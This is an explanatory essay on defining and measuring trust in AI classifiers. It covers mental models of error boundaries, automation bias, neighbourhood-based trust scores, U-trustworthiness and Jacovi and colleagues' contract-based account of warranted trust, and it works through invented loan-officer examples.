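# Formalising trust in AI classifiers and representing human mental models of them

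## What it means to trust a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, a spam filter sorts email into wanted and unwanted, and a credit classifier sorts loan applicants into those who will probably repay and those who will probably default. Developers usually build a classifier by machine learning, which means they fit it to a large set of past cases whose correct categories are known, then run it on new cases. Many classifiers also give a confidence value, which is the estimated probability that the answer is correct. Confidence values are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct.

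In medicine, lending and the courts, a person often makes the decision with advice from a classifier. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a repeating cycle. The environment supplies an input x, such as a patient's record. The classifier h recommends an action h(x), which may be wrong. The person then makes a decision u, and the environment returns a reward r. The reward depends on the decision, the best action (hidden from the person until then), and the time and other resources spent. The total reward over many rounds measures how well the person and classifier perform together.

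The outcome of this cycle depends on when the person follows the classifier and when they override it. People commonly attribute these decisions to trust, a word that can mean several things.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trustworthiness is a classifier's capability to do what someone trusts it to do. Trust is a user's belief, when something is at stake, that the classifier will do what the user expects of it. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the classifier's answer, whether or not the user trusts it.

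Users may not trust a trustworthy system, because they have to infer its trustworthiness. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, point out that users can be wrong in either direction about whether a system is safe and accurate. People's behaviour also does not always match the trust they report. Some say they trust a system but never use it. In a cross-cultural study that Everett and colleagues cite, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgements about equally on the advice of either. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that people may also have to rely on a system they distrust.

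Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Humans, AI, and Context*, found a similar gap among 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. The users called the app trustworthy and said they trusted it, but they checked its answers before accepting them. They also sometimes decided against using it when the interviewers described higher-stakes situations, such as a sick bird that a vet could not identify. Interviews with a small group of regular users show that the gap exists but are weak evidence of how common it is.

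Some philosophers reject the idea of trusting a machine. They hold that trust is a relation between people and depends on good will or a response to commitments, so a person can only rely on a classifier, as one relies on a chair. ("Reliance" here means dependence without trust, not the behaviour defined above.) Everett and colleagues reply that people treat AI systems as things they can trust, and that this psychology needs studying whether or not the philosophers are right. This reply doesn't answer the conceptual objection, but a loan officer who expects a correct answer from a classifier, and stands to lose if it is wrong, has an attitude worth describing even if it shouldn't be called trust.

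### Vulnerability and uncertainty

Most definitions of trust in AI go back to two works, the older of which is about people in organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of another, expecting that the other will do something that matters to the first party, whether or not the first party can monitor or control them. Being vulnerable means having something important to lose.

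Mayer and colleagues use this condition to distinguish trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. This cooperation involves little risk and therefore no trust. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, which makes staff less willing to bring it. Similarly, a user may know exactly which cases a classifier gets wrong and therefore not trust it on them.

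The definition needs some adjustment to fit a classifier. Mayer and colleagues meant it for a trusted party who appears to act with volition, and they based trustworthiness on ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability applies to classifiers well enough, as does their point that it is specific to a domain. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) observe in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that benevolence and integrity do not fit software well.

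Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, supplied the version that most research on machines now uses. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, and the agent may be a person or a machine. In place of the three personal qualities they list three kinds of information on which trust can rest:

- performance, or what the automation does and how reliably;
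- process, or how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation;
- purpose, or why its designers built it and whether the present use falls within that intent.

Both conditions are necessary. An officer who already knew which applicants would repay would not need to trust anything, and an officer with nothing to lose from a bad loan would not be trusting in this sense. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) therefore concludes that asking users whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither their trust nor the model's trustworthiness.

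Mayer and colleagues treat trust as a willingness, while Lee and See treat it as an attitude. *Trust Us* combines the two in a model where a person weighs their attitude towards the classifier against the perceived risk, then forms an intention to rely on it or not. For example, a loan officer might think equally well of the classifier all day but follow it on a small loan and not on a large one. People also do not always act on their intention. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on. Researchers therefore cannot measure people's trust only by counting how often they follow advice.

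### Mental models and error boundaries

A person deciding whether to follow a classifier needs some idea of how it behaves. Psychologists call this a mental model, a simplified internal picture that people use to explain and predict the world. In *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, Holstein and Satzger (2025) argue that people working with AI need several mental models, covering the subject matter, how the system processes information, and where their own strengths and the system's complement each other. They also stress that these models change with experience.

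For a classifier, the part that matters most is the user's belief about when it is right and wrong. Bansal and colleagues make this precise. The error boundary of a classifier h is a function

f : (x, h(x)) → {T, F}

which takes the value T where the classifier's answer is correct and F where it is not. This differs from the decision boundary, which divides inputs by the answer they receive. A credit classifier's decision boundary separates the applicants it would approve from those it would refuse. Its error boundary separates correct answers from mistakes, and there will be approvals and refusals on both sides.

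The user's mental model, in its simplest form, is a second function

m : x′ → {T, F}

which marks the inputs on which the user expects a correct answer. The prime on x′ is there because user and classifier may see different things. A doctor may know that a patient skips medication, which the electronic record omits, while the classifier may have the latest test results. A richer mental model would give a probability in place of a plain yes or no, and would take the classifier's answer and its confidence into account.

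When m and f differ, the user either follows a wrong answer (m = T, f = F) or overrides a right one (m = F, f = T).

### A loan officer and a classifier

An invented example shows how many errors these mismatches can cause. Two thirds of a bank's loan applicants are salaried and one third are self-employed. The classifier is right on 95% of the salaried applicants and 50% of the self-employed, or 80% overall. The loan officer, working alone, is right on 70% of each group. The table gives the number of correct decisions for 300 applicants.

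| What the officer does | Salaried (200) | Self-employed (100) | All (300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the classifier | 140 | 70 | 210 (70%) |
| Always follows it | 190 | 50 | 240 (80%) |
| Follows it only on salaried applicants | 190 | 70 | 260 (86.7%) |
| Follows it only on self-employed applicants | 140 | 50 | 190 (63.3%) |

The last three rows have the same classifier and equally skilled officers, and differ only in the officer's mental model. An officer who thinks the classifier is equally good on everyone will always follow it and get 80% of cases right. One who knows where it fails gets 86.7% right, which is better than either could do alone. Researchers call this complementary performance. An officer who confuses its strong and weak cases, perhaps believing that software works best on irregular incomes, gets 63.3% right and would do better without the classifier.

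Appropriate trust, which many authors call calibrated trust, is trust that matches the classifier's actual trustworthiness. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found no single agreed definition of it, and the example suggests one reason. The officer who always follows the classifier might believe, correctly, that it is right 80% of the time, but still loses 20 good decisions. Besides calibration, Lee and See call for resolution, meaning that differences in capability produce matching differences in trust, and specificity, meaning that trust attaches to particular functions or situations. The officer's trust is well calibrated on average but has poor specificity. Haritz and colleagues accordingly hold that calibrated trust requires a sufficiently accurate mental model, in which users know under what conditions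 the system is likely to succeed and where it fails.

Confidence values have the same weakness. A classifier that reported 80% confidence in every answer would be calibrated, since 80% of its answers are right, but the officer wouldn't learn which answers to override. Values of 95% for the salaried and 50% for the self-employed would also be calibrated, and would show the officer the best policy.

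Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By these definitions, the officer in the third row over-relies ten times, once for each salaried applicant the classifier gets wrong, although nothing the officer knows could have identified those ten. It seems fairer to judge the officer's policy than each decision. Over-reliance then means following the classifier more often than would give the best expected result, and under-reliance means following it less often. In this sense, accepting its answers on self-employed applicants is over-reliance, and ignoring them on salaried applicants is under-reliance.

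### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Both failures predate modern classifiers. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also mention paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount contrary information. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of omission, in which the user fails to act because the system raised no alarm, from errors of commission, in which the user acts on the system's wrong advice. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency to reject automated advice in favour of one's own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. Someone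 with an accurate mental model of the system would show neither tendency.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard diagnostic categories, helped by suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. However, the suggestions were simulated, and the ten correct ones at the start encouraged the radiologists to form too favourable a mental model of the product.

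Other designs give smaller effects. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate beside them. The task is numerical estimation, not classification, but the design isolates the bias well because it records the cases in which wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. This happened about 7% of the time. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. The AI still improved the experts' performance overall.

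Automation bias and a net benefit can thus occur together. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a radiography experiment in which participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points after correct feedback and fell by 4.8 after incorrect feedback. For students, the rise was 13.0 points and the fall 9.6. Given these figures, even feedback that was wrong half the time would have improved accuracy on balance, if people kept reacting to it in the same way.

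Susceptibility also varies between groups. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy to identify targets, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and then let them change their answers. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of a comparable sample of the public. The researchers think military education and exposure to AI contributed, but comparing two existing groups cannot prove this. They also cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Users who rarely see a system fail may have little chance to learn where it fails. One possible remedy listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is to help users form accurate expectations of how a system performs, which amounts to improving their mental models.

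### Four questions

A formal definition of trust in a classifier would let two researchers agree on whether a loan officer trusts it and how much. Some proposals compute a score from the classifier's outputs alone. Others are based on the user's belief that the classifier will fulfil a stated contract, and on whether the classifier's trustworthiness caused that belief.

The loan example makes a strong case that such a definition must represent what the user believes about the classifier when the concern is results, because changing only the officer's beliefs moves the outcome from 63.3% to 86.7%. The example does not show that every useful measure of trust must include those beliefs.

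Researchers can only partly infer those beliefs from people's choices. An officer who follows the classifier on a salaried applicant may think it works well for everyone or only for salaried applicants, and researchers can't tell which until they see what the officer does with a self-employed applicant.

To address this, designers could change the confidence values, change the classifier so that its errors fit what users expect, or tell users where it fails. For the bank, the last option might be as simple as a note about self-employed applicants on the officer's screen, provided the officer reads and believes it.

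## Trust scores computed from the classifier alone

The simplest way to formalise trust in a classifier is to leave the user out and compute a number for each answer. The classifier's confidence is one such number, but it often differs from the observed frequency of correct answers, and a higher value does not always mean the answer is more likely to be right. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proposes an alternative called the trust score, which ignores the classifier's confidence and compares the answer with past cases whose correct labels are known.

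### How the trust score works

Each case is a point in space, with one coordinate per feature, so similar cases lie close together. An answer is suspect if the new case lies nearer to past cases of another category than to those of the predicted one.

The algorithm first removes outliers. For each training case, it finds the radius of the smallest circle around that case that contains k cases of the same category (Jiang and colleagues used k = 10). A large radius means the case is in a sparse region. For each category, the algorithm discards the fraction α of cases with the largest radii and keeps the rest as the category's dense region.

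It then computes the trust score of the classifier h on a new case x:

ξ(h, x) = (distance from x to the nearest other category) / (distance from x to the predicted category)

Both distances are measured to the nearest case left after filtering. The score starts at 0 and has no upper limit, so it is not a probability. A score of 1 means that the two categories are equally close.

Three invented loan applicants show the arithmetic.

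| Applicant | Classifier's answer | Distance to nearest repayer | Distance to nearest defaulter | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Will repay | 2 | 6 | 6/2 = 3 |
| B | Will repay | 4 | 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| C | Will default | 4 | 1 | 4/1 = 4 |

B and C are equally far from the past cases, but the classifier gave them different answers, so one score is low and the other high. Filtering keeps outliers from distorting scores like A's. If one defaulter, far from all the others, had been at a distance of 0.5 from A, then A's score without filtering would have been 0.5/2 = 0.25, which would have made a sound answer look unreliable.

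This formula takes nothing from the classifier except its answer, so Applicant B would score 0.25 whether the classifier was 51% or 99% confident. The method therefore works with any classifier, including one whose internals are secret. For neural networks, researchers often measure distances between the network's internal representations of the inputs, which makes the score depend on the network as well.

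### The guarantee and the first tests

Jiang and colleagues proved that a trust score can indicate whether a classifier agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, an ideal classifier that always picks the most probable category for the input. With enough training data, a sufficiently high score means that the two very probably agree, and a sufficiently low score means that they very probably disagree. Scores in between carry no guarantee. The proof assumes that when an input is clearly closer to one category's dense region than to another's, the closer category is more probable.

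A classifier can agree with the Bayes-optimal classifier and still be wrong. If 55% of applicants with a certain record repay, the Bayes-optimal prediction for them is "will repay", which is wrong 45% of the time. Jiang and colleagues therefore claim that the score can detect unreasonable decisions, not that it must detect errors.

The guarantee also needs a lot of data when there are many features. With n training cases and D features, the bound on the error in locating a dense region shrinks no faster than n^(−1/(2D)). Halving the bound takes at least 16 times as many cases with two features, and about a million times as many with ten. If the data lie near a surface of lower dimension, the dimension of that surface replaces D, so less data is needed.

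Jiang and colleagues ranked test cases by trust score and by the classifier's confidence, then checked how many of the top-ranked answers were right and how many of the bottom-ranked ones were wrong. On five standard datasets with few features, the trust score did better for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression, though its advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On three sets of small images it gave little or no improvement, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 image categories, the result was essentially negative.

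### Later neighbourhood scores

Later comparisons were less favourable to the original score, even on data with few features. In *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022) compared it with confidence and with their own method, NeighborAgg. NeighborAgg uses the classifier's probabilities and a case's similarity to several neighbours in every category, and learns from held-out data how much weight to give each. The table shows some of their results as AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 50%.

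| Data | Classifier | Confidence | Trust score | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter recognition | Logistic regression | 85.3% | 95.8% | 99.1% |
| Letter recognition | Random forest | 93.9% | 91.0% | 96.5% |
| Card default | Logistic regression | 65.2% | 61.6% | 67.6% |
| CIFAR-10 images | Neural network | 83.7% | 87.0% | 87.5% |

The trust score helped the weaker letter classifier but did worse than confidence for the stronger one. On card default, the closest of these datasets to the loan example, it did worse than confidence for all three types of classifier that Xiong and colleagues tried.

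By 2025 the original score was mainly a point of departure. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, describe it as ineffective on high-dimensional images. They study selective classification, in which a system answers only when a score is high enough and otherwise abstains, perhaps passing the case to a person. A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, implies that the best score for this purpose is the ratio

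s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x)

where p_c and p_w are the probability densities of the inputs that the classifier gets right and wrong. Nobody knows these densities exactly. One of Heng and Soh's scores approximates the ratio by comparing the new input's distance to training examples the classifier got right with its distance to examples it got wrong. The original trust score looks for the boundary between categories, while this one looks for the error boundary.

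Heng and Soh tested the scores on CLIP, a model that matches images to text, using a standard image collection and six variants such as sketches and corrupted photographs. On their scale, 0 means every right answer is ranked above every wrong one, and 1 is no better than abstaining at random. The model's top probability scored 0.387 and the new distance score 0.225. The gap between the model's two highest raw outputs, which doesn't use neighbours, did better at 0.200. Combining that gap with the distance score gave the best result, 0.163. On product reviews, the best combination scored 0.354, barely better than the top probability's 0.368.

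Other recent results also support using neighbourhood information as a supplement. In *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025), a score based on representative examples of each category raised the average AUC over ten image datasets from 82.2% to 87.0%. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) found that scores based on the classifier's probabilities were best at catching ordinary errors, but that geometric scores did better on convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, when the inputs differed more from the training data.

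*Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) applies the 2018 score to conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible labels instead of one. The standard method can guarantee that 90% of the sets contain the true label, but the failures may cluster where the classifier is confidently wrong. Kaur and colleagues adjusted the sets using both confidence and the trust score. Across groups of ImageNet photographs with similar values of both, the average departure from the 90% target fell from 6.4 to 4.4 percentage points, but the average set grew from about 4 labels to 22. On another collection, of scenes with many rare categories, the departure fell from 5.6 to 1.7 points and the sets became smaller.

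### U-trustworthiness

These scores assess single answers. In *U-Trustworthy Models. Reliability, Competence, and Confidence in Decision-Making*, Vashistha and Farahi (2024) instead assess the whole classifier by the decisions it makes possible. They start from a relation familiar in philosophy, "A trusts B to do X", where A is the user, B the classifier and X the task. They then remove A and ask only whether B is trustworthy to do X.

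Their definition covers classifiers with two categories and tasks in which someone acts on every case that scores above a threshold. The threshold may vary with the circumstances of the case. A utility function U assigns gains to right decisions and losses to wrong ones, and 𝒰 is a class of such functions. A classifier is U-trustworthy when it meets three conditions:

- reliance, meaning that a threshold rule exists that achieves the goal;
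- competence, meaning that no other classifier could yield a higher expected utility for any U in 𝒰;
- confidence, meaning that test data support the claim of competence statistically.

"Reliance" here is a property of the classifier, not the user's behaviour, and "confidence" refers to statistical evidence, not the classifier's confidence values.

Vashistha and Farahi prove that a classifier is competent in this sense if it ranks cases correctly from most to least probable, even if its confidence values are badly calibrated. This is because a threshold only divides a ranking in two, so any scores that preserve the order allow the same divisions.

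For example, suppose a bank gains 1 on each repaid loan and loses 1 on each default. Four equally common kinds of applicant repay 90%, 70%, 40% and 20% of the time. The best policy is to lend only to the first two kinds, which earns an expected 1.2 for every four applicants, one of each kind. A classifier that scores the four kinds 0.60, 0.58, 0.53 and 0.51 is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.55 produces this policy. A classifier that scores everyone 0.55 is perfectly calibrated, since 55% of all applicants repay, but the bank can then only lend to everyone, earning 0.4, or to nobody, earning nothing.

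Vashistha and Farahi found the same pattern in 400 simulated datasets. A miscalibrated classifier that ranked correctly achieved about the same maximum utility as the ideal one, while a calibrated classifier built to rank badly did consistently worse. Calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for high utility in tasks of this kind.

They therefore recommend choosing between classifiers by AUC, which here means the chance that a random positive case, such as an applicant who will repay, scores higher than a random negative one. A classifier matches the ideal AUC only if it ranks cases correctly. In a test on predicting home ownership from US survey data, a random forest had the higher AUC (0.797 against 0.788), while logistic regression had the higher accuracy (0.736 against 0.731). The random forest also had the higher maximum utility (0.744 against 0.739), but each figure has a margin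 of ±0.004, so this is slight evidence for choosing by AUC.

The theorem is also less useful for real choices than the recommendation suggests, because it concerns classifiers that reach the ideal AUC. When two classifiers fall short of it, the one with the higher AUC may still rank cases worse around the threshold that matters to a particular bank. Nobody knows the ideal AUC for a real problem, so it is difficult to test whether a classifier has reached it, as Vashistha and Farahi concede. This makes the third condition hard to satisfy.

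They also limit the definition to tasks that need a decision and not an accurate probability. This excludes a bank that sets interest rates by each applicant's risk, because it needs the probabilities themselves. For inference tasks, *I-trustworthy Models. A framework for trustworthiness evaluation of probabilistic classifiers* (Vashistha and Farahi, 2025) does require calibration, in a local form that is stricter than a match on average. Whether calibration matters to trustworthiness therefore depends on the task.

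### Trustworthiness without a user

An advantage of all these measures is that anyone with labelled cases can test whether high-scoring answers are right more often. Two laboratories with the same classifier and data will also get the same result. Some uses of the scores don't require knowing what users believe. For example, Jiang and colleagues suggest sending low-scoring cases to a human operator and watching for falling scores as a sign that the inputs have changed since training.

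They also suggest showing users the score to help them decide whether to trust the system, but their experiments involved no users. Suppose two loan officers see a trust score of 3 for applicant A. One knows this means A is three times as close to past repayers as to past defaulters, and follows the classifier. The other reads 3 as a mark out of ten and overrides it. The officers see the same score but differ in what they believe and do, so the score cannot measure either officer's trust. It would also be the same for a loan of fifty pounds or fifty thousand, although trust requires something to be at stake.

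U-trustworthiness has a similar gap, because it measures what the best threshold would achieve and not what a person would do. An officer using the miscalibrated classifier above might read its scores as probabilities and lend whenever repayment seemed more likely than not. All four scores exceed 0.5, so the officer would lend to everyone and earn 0.4, exactly as with the useless calibrated classifier. To get the full 1.2, someone has to find the right threshold from past outcomes and persuade the officer to use it. (Even calibrated values can mislead a rational user, but that is a separate result.)

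These objections succeed against the trust score as a definition of trust, which its name suggests it is, but they have much less force against it as a definition of trustworthiness. Trustworthiness is a property of the classifier, so a good definition of it should give the same result whoever uses the system and whether or not they trust it. Vashistha and Farahi acknowledge that they leave out the user, and call their work a first step towards an account of the full three-part relation.

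Trust is appropriate when the user's belief matches the classifier's real capability, so assessing it requires a measure of this kind. A bank might find from its records that answers with a trust score above 3 are right 95% of the time. It could then ask its officers how often they expect such answers to be right. An officer who said 70% would trust them too little.

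## Trust as belief that a stated contract will hold

A definition of trust, unlike a definition of trustworthiness, has to include the person who trusts. Alon Jacovi, Ana Marasović, Tim Miller and Yoav Goldberg proposed one in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They start from the premise that a person always trusts a classifier to do something in particular, and that researchers should state what that is before they discuss the trust. They call this statement a contract.

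### The definitions

For a person H, a model M and a contract C, the definitions are:

- **Trustworthiness:** M is trustworthy to C if it is capable of maintaining C.
- **Trust:** H trusts M to C if H perceives that M is trustworthy to C and accepts vulnerability to M's actions.
- **Distrust:** H distrusts M to C if H perceives that M is not trustworthy to C and therefore does not accept vulnerability to M's actions.
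- **Warranted trust:** H's trust is warranted if M's trustworthiness caused it, and unwarranted otherwise.

H must also perceive a risk, which means seeing an outcome as both undesirable and possible. Distrust includes a belief that the model may fail, so it is more than a lack of trust. A loan officer who has never thought about the bank's classifier neither trusts nor distrusts it.

Suppose the contract requires the bank's classifier to be right on at least 90% of applicants. The classifier is right on 95% of salaried applicants, 50% of the self-employed and 80% overall, so it is not trustworthy to this contract. It is trustworthy to a narrower contract that covers only salaried applicants. Jacovi and colleagues quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who was sure that his word processor would handle simple documents and equally sure that it would crash on long ones. Hoffman concluded that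 trust is not a single state. Jacovi and colleagues agree, but think a person's trust in one particular contract can be a single state.

A contract can cover properties other than accuracy, such as privacy, transparency and non-discrimination, which are all in the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) makes contracts more specific and scores how well a system fulfils them. In one toy example, the system scores 1 if its accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 if it is between 70% and 90%, and 0 if it is lower. The bank's classifier would score 1 on salaried applicants, 0 on the self-employed and 0.5 overall. The score can fall as conditions change and rise again when developers retrain the system. It doesn't measure whether the officer believes the classifier will fulfil the contract.

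### From commitments to capabilities

The idea of a contract comes from philosophy. Katherine Hawley proposed in 2014 that trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Distrusting them means believing that they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Hawley thought that this commitment, rather than the other person's motives or good will, distinguishes trust from mere reliance. For example, colleagues may rely on someone who always brings too much lunch to work, but that person has made no commitment to feed them.

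Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in Cases of Trust and Distrust*, uses the term "contractual trust" for the relation in which one party trusts another to perform an action. Tallant also gives a counterexample to Hawley's definitions, in which Hilary is confident that an online shop will keep its promise to deliver before Christmas but buys from a local shop to support it. She recognises the online shop's commitment and does not rely on it, so Hawley's definition wrongly implies that she distrusts it. Tallant therefore adds that distrust requires reservations about the other party. On this account, trust does not require actual reliance, as long as one believes one could rely on the other party if necessary.

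Jacovi and colleagues' definition of distrust already includes the first correction, in the word "therefore". It is less clear whether their definition of trust includes the second. Suppose a bank bars its officers from using the classifier on very large loans, and one officer is sure it would get them right. The officer can still trust it on those loans by Tallant's account. Under Jacovi and colleagues' definition, the officer can trust it only if accepting vulnerability means being willing to be exposed to the classifier's mistakes, rather than actually being exposed to them.

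Jacovi and colleagues also changed the role of commitment. Hawley imagined two armed strangers meeting in a lawless desert. One might confidently predict that the other won't shoot, but since nobody has promised anything, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. A classifier makes no promises either. Jacovi and colleagues require only that it be able to maintain the contract, and they place the obligation to honour the contract on its developer.

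This account works well when the developer has documented what the classifier is for, but less well when a user assumes a contract the developer never offered, as when a loan officer uses a credit classifier to spot forged payslips. By Hawley's definition, an officer who knows that nobody promised this relies on the classifier but doesn't trust it. Jacovi and colleagues allow contracts to be implicit, but urge developers to state them explicitly so that users don't assume the wrong ones.

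### Trusting a classifier that is right half the time

Jacovi and colleagues' main example is a classifier with two categories that is right only 50% of the time, no better than chance. Its errors may still follow a pattern. If an explanation shows users which kinds of input it tends to get right, they can trust it more on those inputs, even though its overall accuracy has not changed and seems too low to trust.

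An invented example shows how much the pattern matters. Of 200 loan applicants, half are salaried and half are self-employed, and an officer working alone is right on 70% of each group. One classifier guesses at random, so it is right 50% of the time on average. Another is right on 90% of the salaried applicants and 10% of the self-employed, which also averages 50%. The table gives the expected number of correct decisions.

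| What the officer does | Random classifier | Patterned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Never follows it | 140 | 140 |
| Always follows it | 100 | 100 |
| Follows it only on salaried applicants | 120 | 160 |
| Follows it on salaried applicants and does the opposite on the self-employed | 100 | 180 |

An officer who knows the pattern can do much better with the classifier than either would alone. In the last row, the officer benefits from the classifier's failures by expecting it to be wrong about the self-employed. This knowledge is useful, but it isn't trust that the classifier will be right about them.

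Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means believing that the patterns separating its correct answers from its mistakes are available to the user, not that the model performs well in general. In other words, the user needs a mental model of the error boundary. They note that calibrated confidence values can provide one.

They also say that an explanation can make a model more trustworthy by revealing these patterns. This fits poorly with their definition of trustworthiness as a property of the classifier, since showing the officer an explanation does not change which applicants the classifier gets right. A pattern that is clear to a statistician may also mean nothing to a loan officer. It seems better to treat the explanation as a part of the system with its own contract, such as "shows loan officers where the classifier tends to fail", and to test this contract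 with loan officers.

### The causal test of warrant

Some trust is unrelated to how well a classifier works. Jacovi and colleagues describe a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Good interfaces and good models often go together, since a well-funded project can afford both, but the interface does not make the model accurate. If someone secretly made the model worse and left the interface alone, the user would trust it as much as before, so this trust is unwarranted. Trust is warranted when it is based on the model's performance, because a change in performance could then change the trust.

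Formally, a person H's trust in a model M is justified if it is theoretically possible to change M's capability to maintain the contract C in a way that changes H's trust. Sociologists usually consider trust between people justified if the trusted person did not betray it. Jacovi and colleagues find this test unsuitable for AI. A capable and well-meaning person may fail because of a cold, which makes it hard to say whether they were trustworthy. Jacovi and colleagues think a stricter, causal test is possible for a model because it has no real intentions and its capabilities are well defined.

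They accept the odd consequence that trust in a trustworthy model can be unwarranted. If the user in the interface example is relying on an excellent model, nothing will go wrong, but only by luck.

*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) presents the same ideas in a two-by-two table, where trust is warranted if the machine is trustworthy and unwarranted if it is not. The paper adds that the trustworthiness must cause the trust, but the table does not represent this condition. The difference this makes can be seen with four loan officers, who each believe that a classifier is right on at least 90% of applicants.

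| Is the classifier right on at least 90%? | Why the officer trusts it | Does the trust match its trustworthiness? | Would the trust respond to a change in its capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Its past results | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Its polished interface | Yes | No |
| No | Its polished interface | No | No |
| No | A lucky run of results | No | Yes |

The second officer has appropriate trust that is unwarranted. The fourth officer is a harder case, because the trust meets only one of two conditions that Jacovi and colleagues treat as equivalent. A classifier that is right 80% of the time will get ten applicants in a row right about 11% of the time, and an officer who sees this may believe that it meets the 90% contract. This trust passes the test of change, because the officer would not have seen such a run from a much worse classifier. However, the classifier's trustworthiness cannot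 have caused the trust, because the classifier is not trustworthy to this contract.

The word "theoretically" also makes the test too easy to pass. Even an officer who trusts the classifier because of its interface would probably notice if it began to reject every applicant. A useful test would specify how large a change in capability it takes to change the officer's trust, but the definition sets no threshold.

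### Reasoning and track record

Jacovi and colleagues divide the causes of warranted trust into two types. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning. The user must understand how the model actually reaches its answers and find that this process matches their prior idea of good reasoning. A loan officer might gain intrinsic trust on learning that the classifier considers income and past repayments but ignores first names. Even a simple model may not earn this kind of trust. A layperson can follow a small decision tree, which is a short series of questions, but can't tell whether they are the right questions without knowing how a specialist should reason.

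Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, as when patients trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. It depends on whether the evaluation is itself trustworthy. Jacovi and colleagues discuss three kinds of evidence:

- An expert can vouch for the model, although the user must then trust the expert.
- Results from real use are realistic, but conditions may change and the correct answers may be missing. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.
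- Test sets have known answers and can target a particular contract, such as equal performance across races, but they may not resemble future cases.

The measure must also represent the contract. Fairness, for example, has several formal measures that each capture a different aspect, and no model can satisfy them all.

Researchers disagree about whether users need to know a model's reasoning. *Trust in AI* (2022) argues that people's trust depends on information about what a model does. On this view, the ability to run the model at will on chosen inputs is both necessary and sufficient for trust, while interpretability, or insight into the model's inner workings, is neither necessary nor sufficient. Interpretability can still help, since users may need fewer examples and may not have to state the contract so exactly, but it raises the question of whether the explanations are trustworthy.

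Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe this problem as a regress. If a second program explains the first, someone has to check the second, perhaps with a third. They also discuss computational reliabilism, an alternative that does not require anyone to look inside the system. It justifies belief in the system's outputs by the system's technical performance, the scientific practice behind it and scrutiny by the relevant community. The drawback is that a system can remain reliable overall after a rare but disastrous error, such as missing a patient's cancer.

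Running the model may be enough in principle, but an ordinary user can run it only a limited number of times. Suppose the bank's classifier fails on an occupation that makes up 2% of applicants. An officer who tries it on 20 random applicants has about a 67% chance of seeing none from that occupation. An accurate explanation might reveal the problem immediately. But Everett and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether interpretability increases people's trust, so a good explanation may not affect trust as its designers expect.

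### A three-step protocol

Asking users whether they trust a model cannot show whether their trust is warranted. Jacovi and colleagues suggest a procedure based on their causal definition:

1. Measure the user's trust.
2. Change the model's real trustworthiness, for instance by handicapping it, improving its predictions or replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure the user's trust again.

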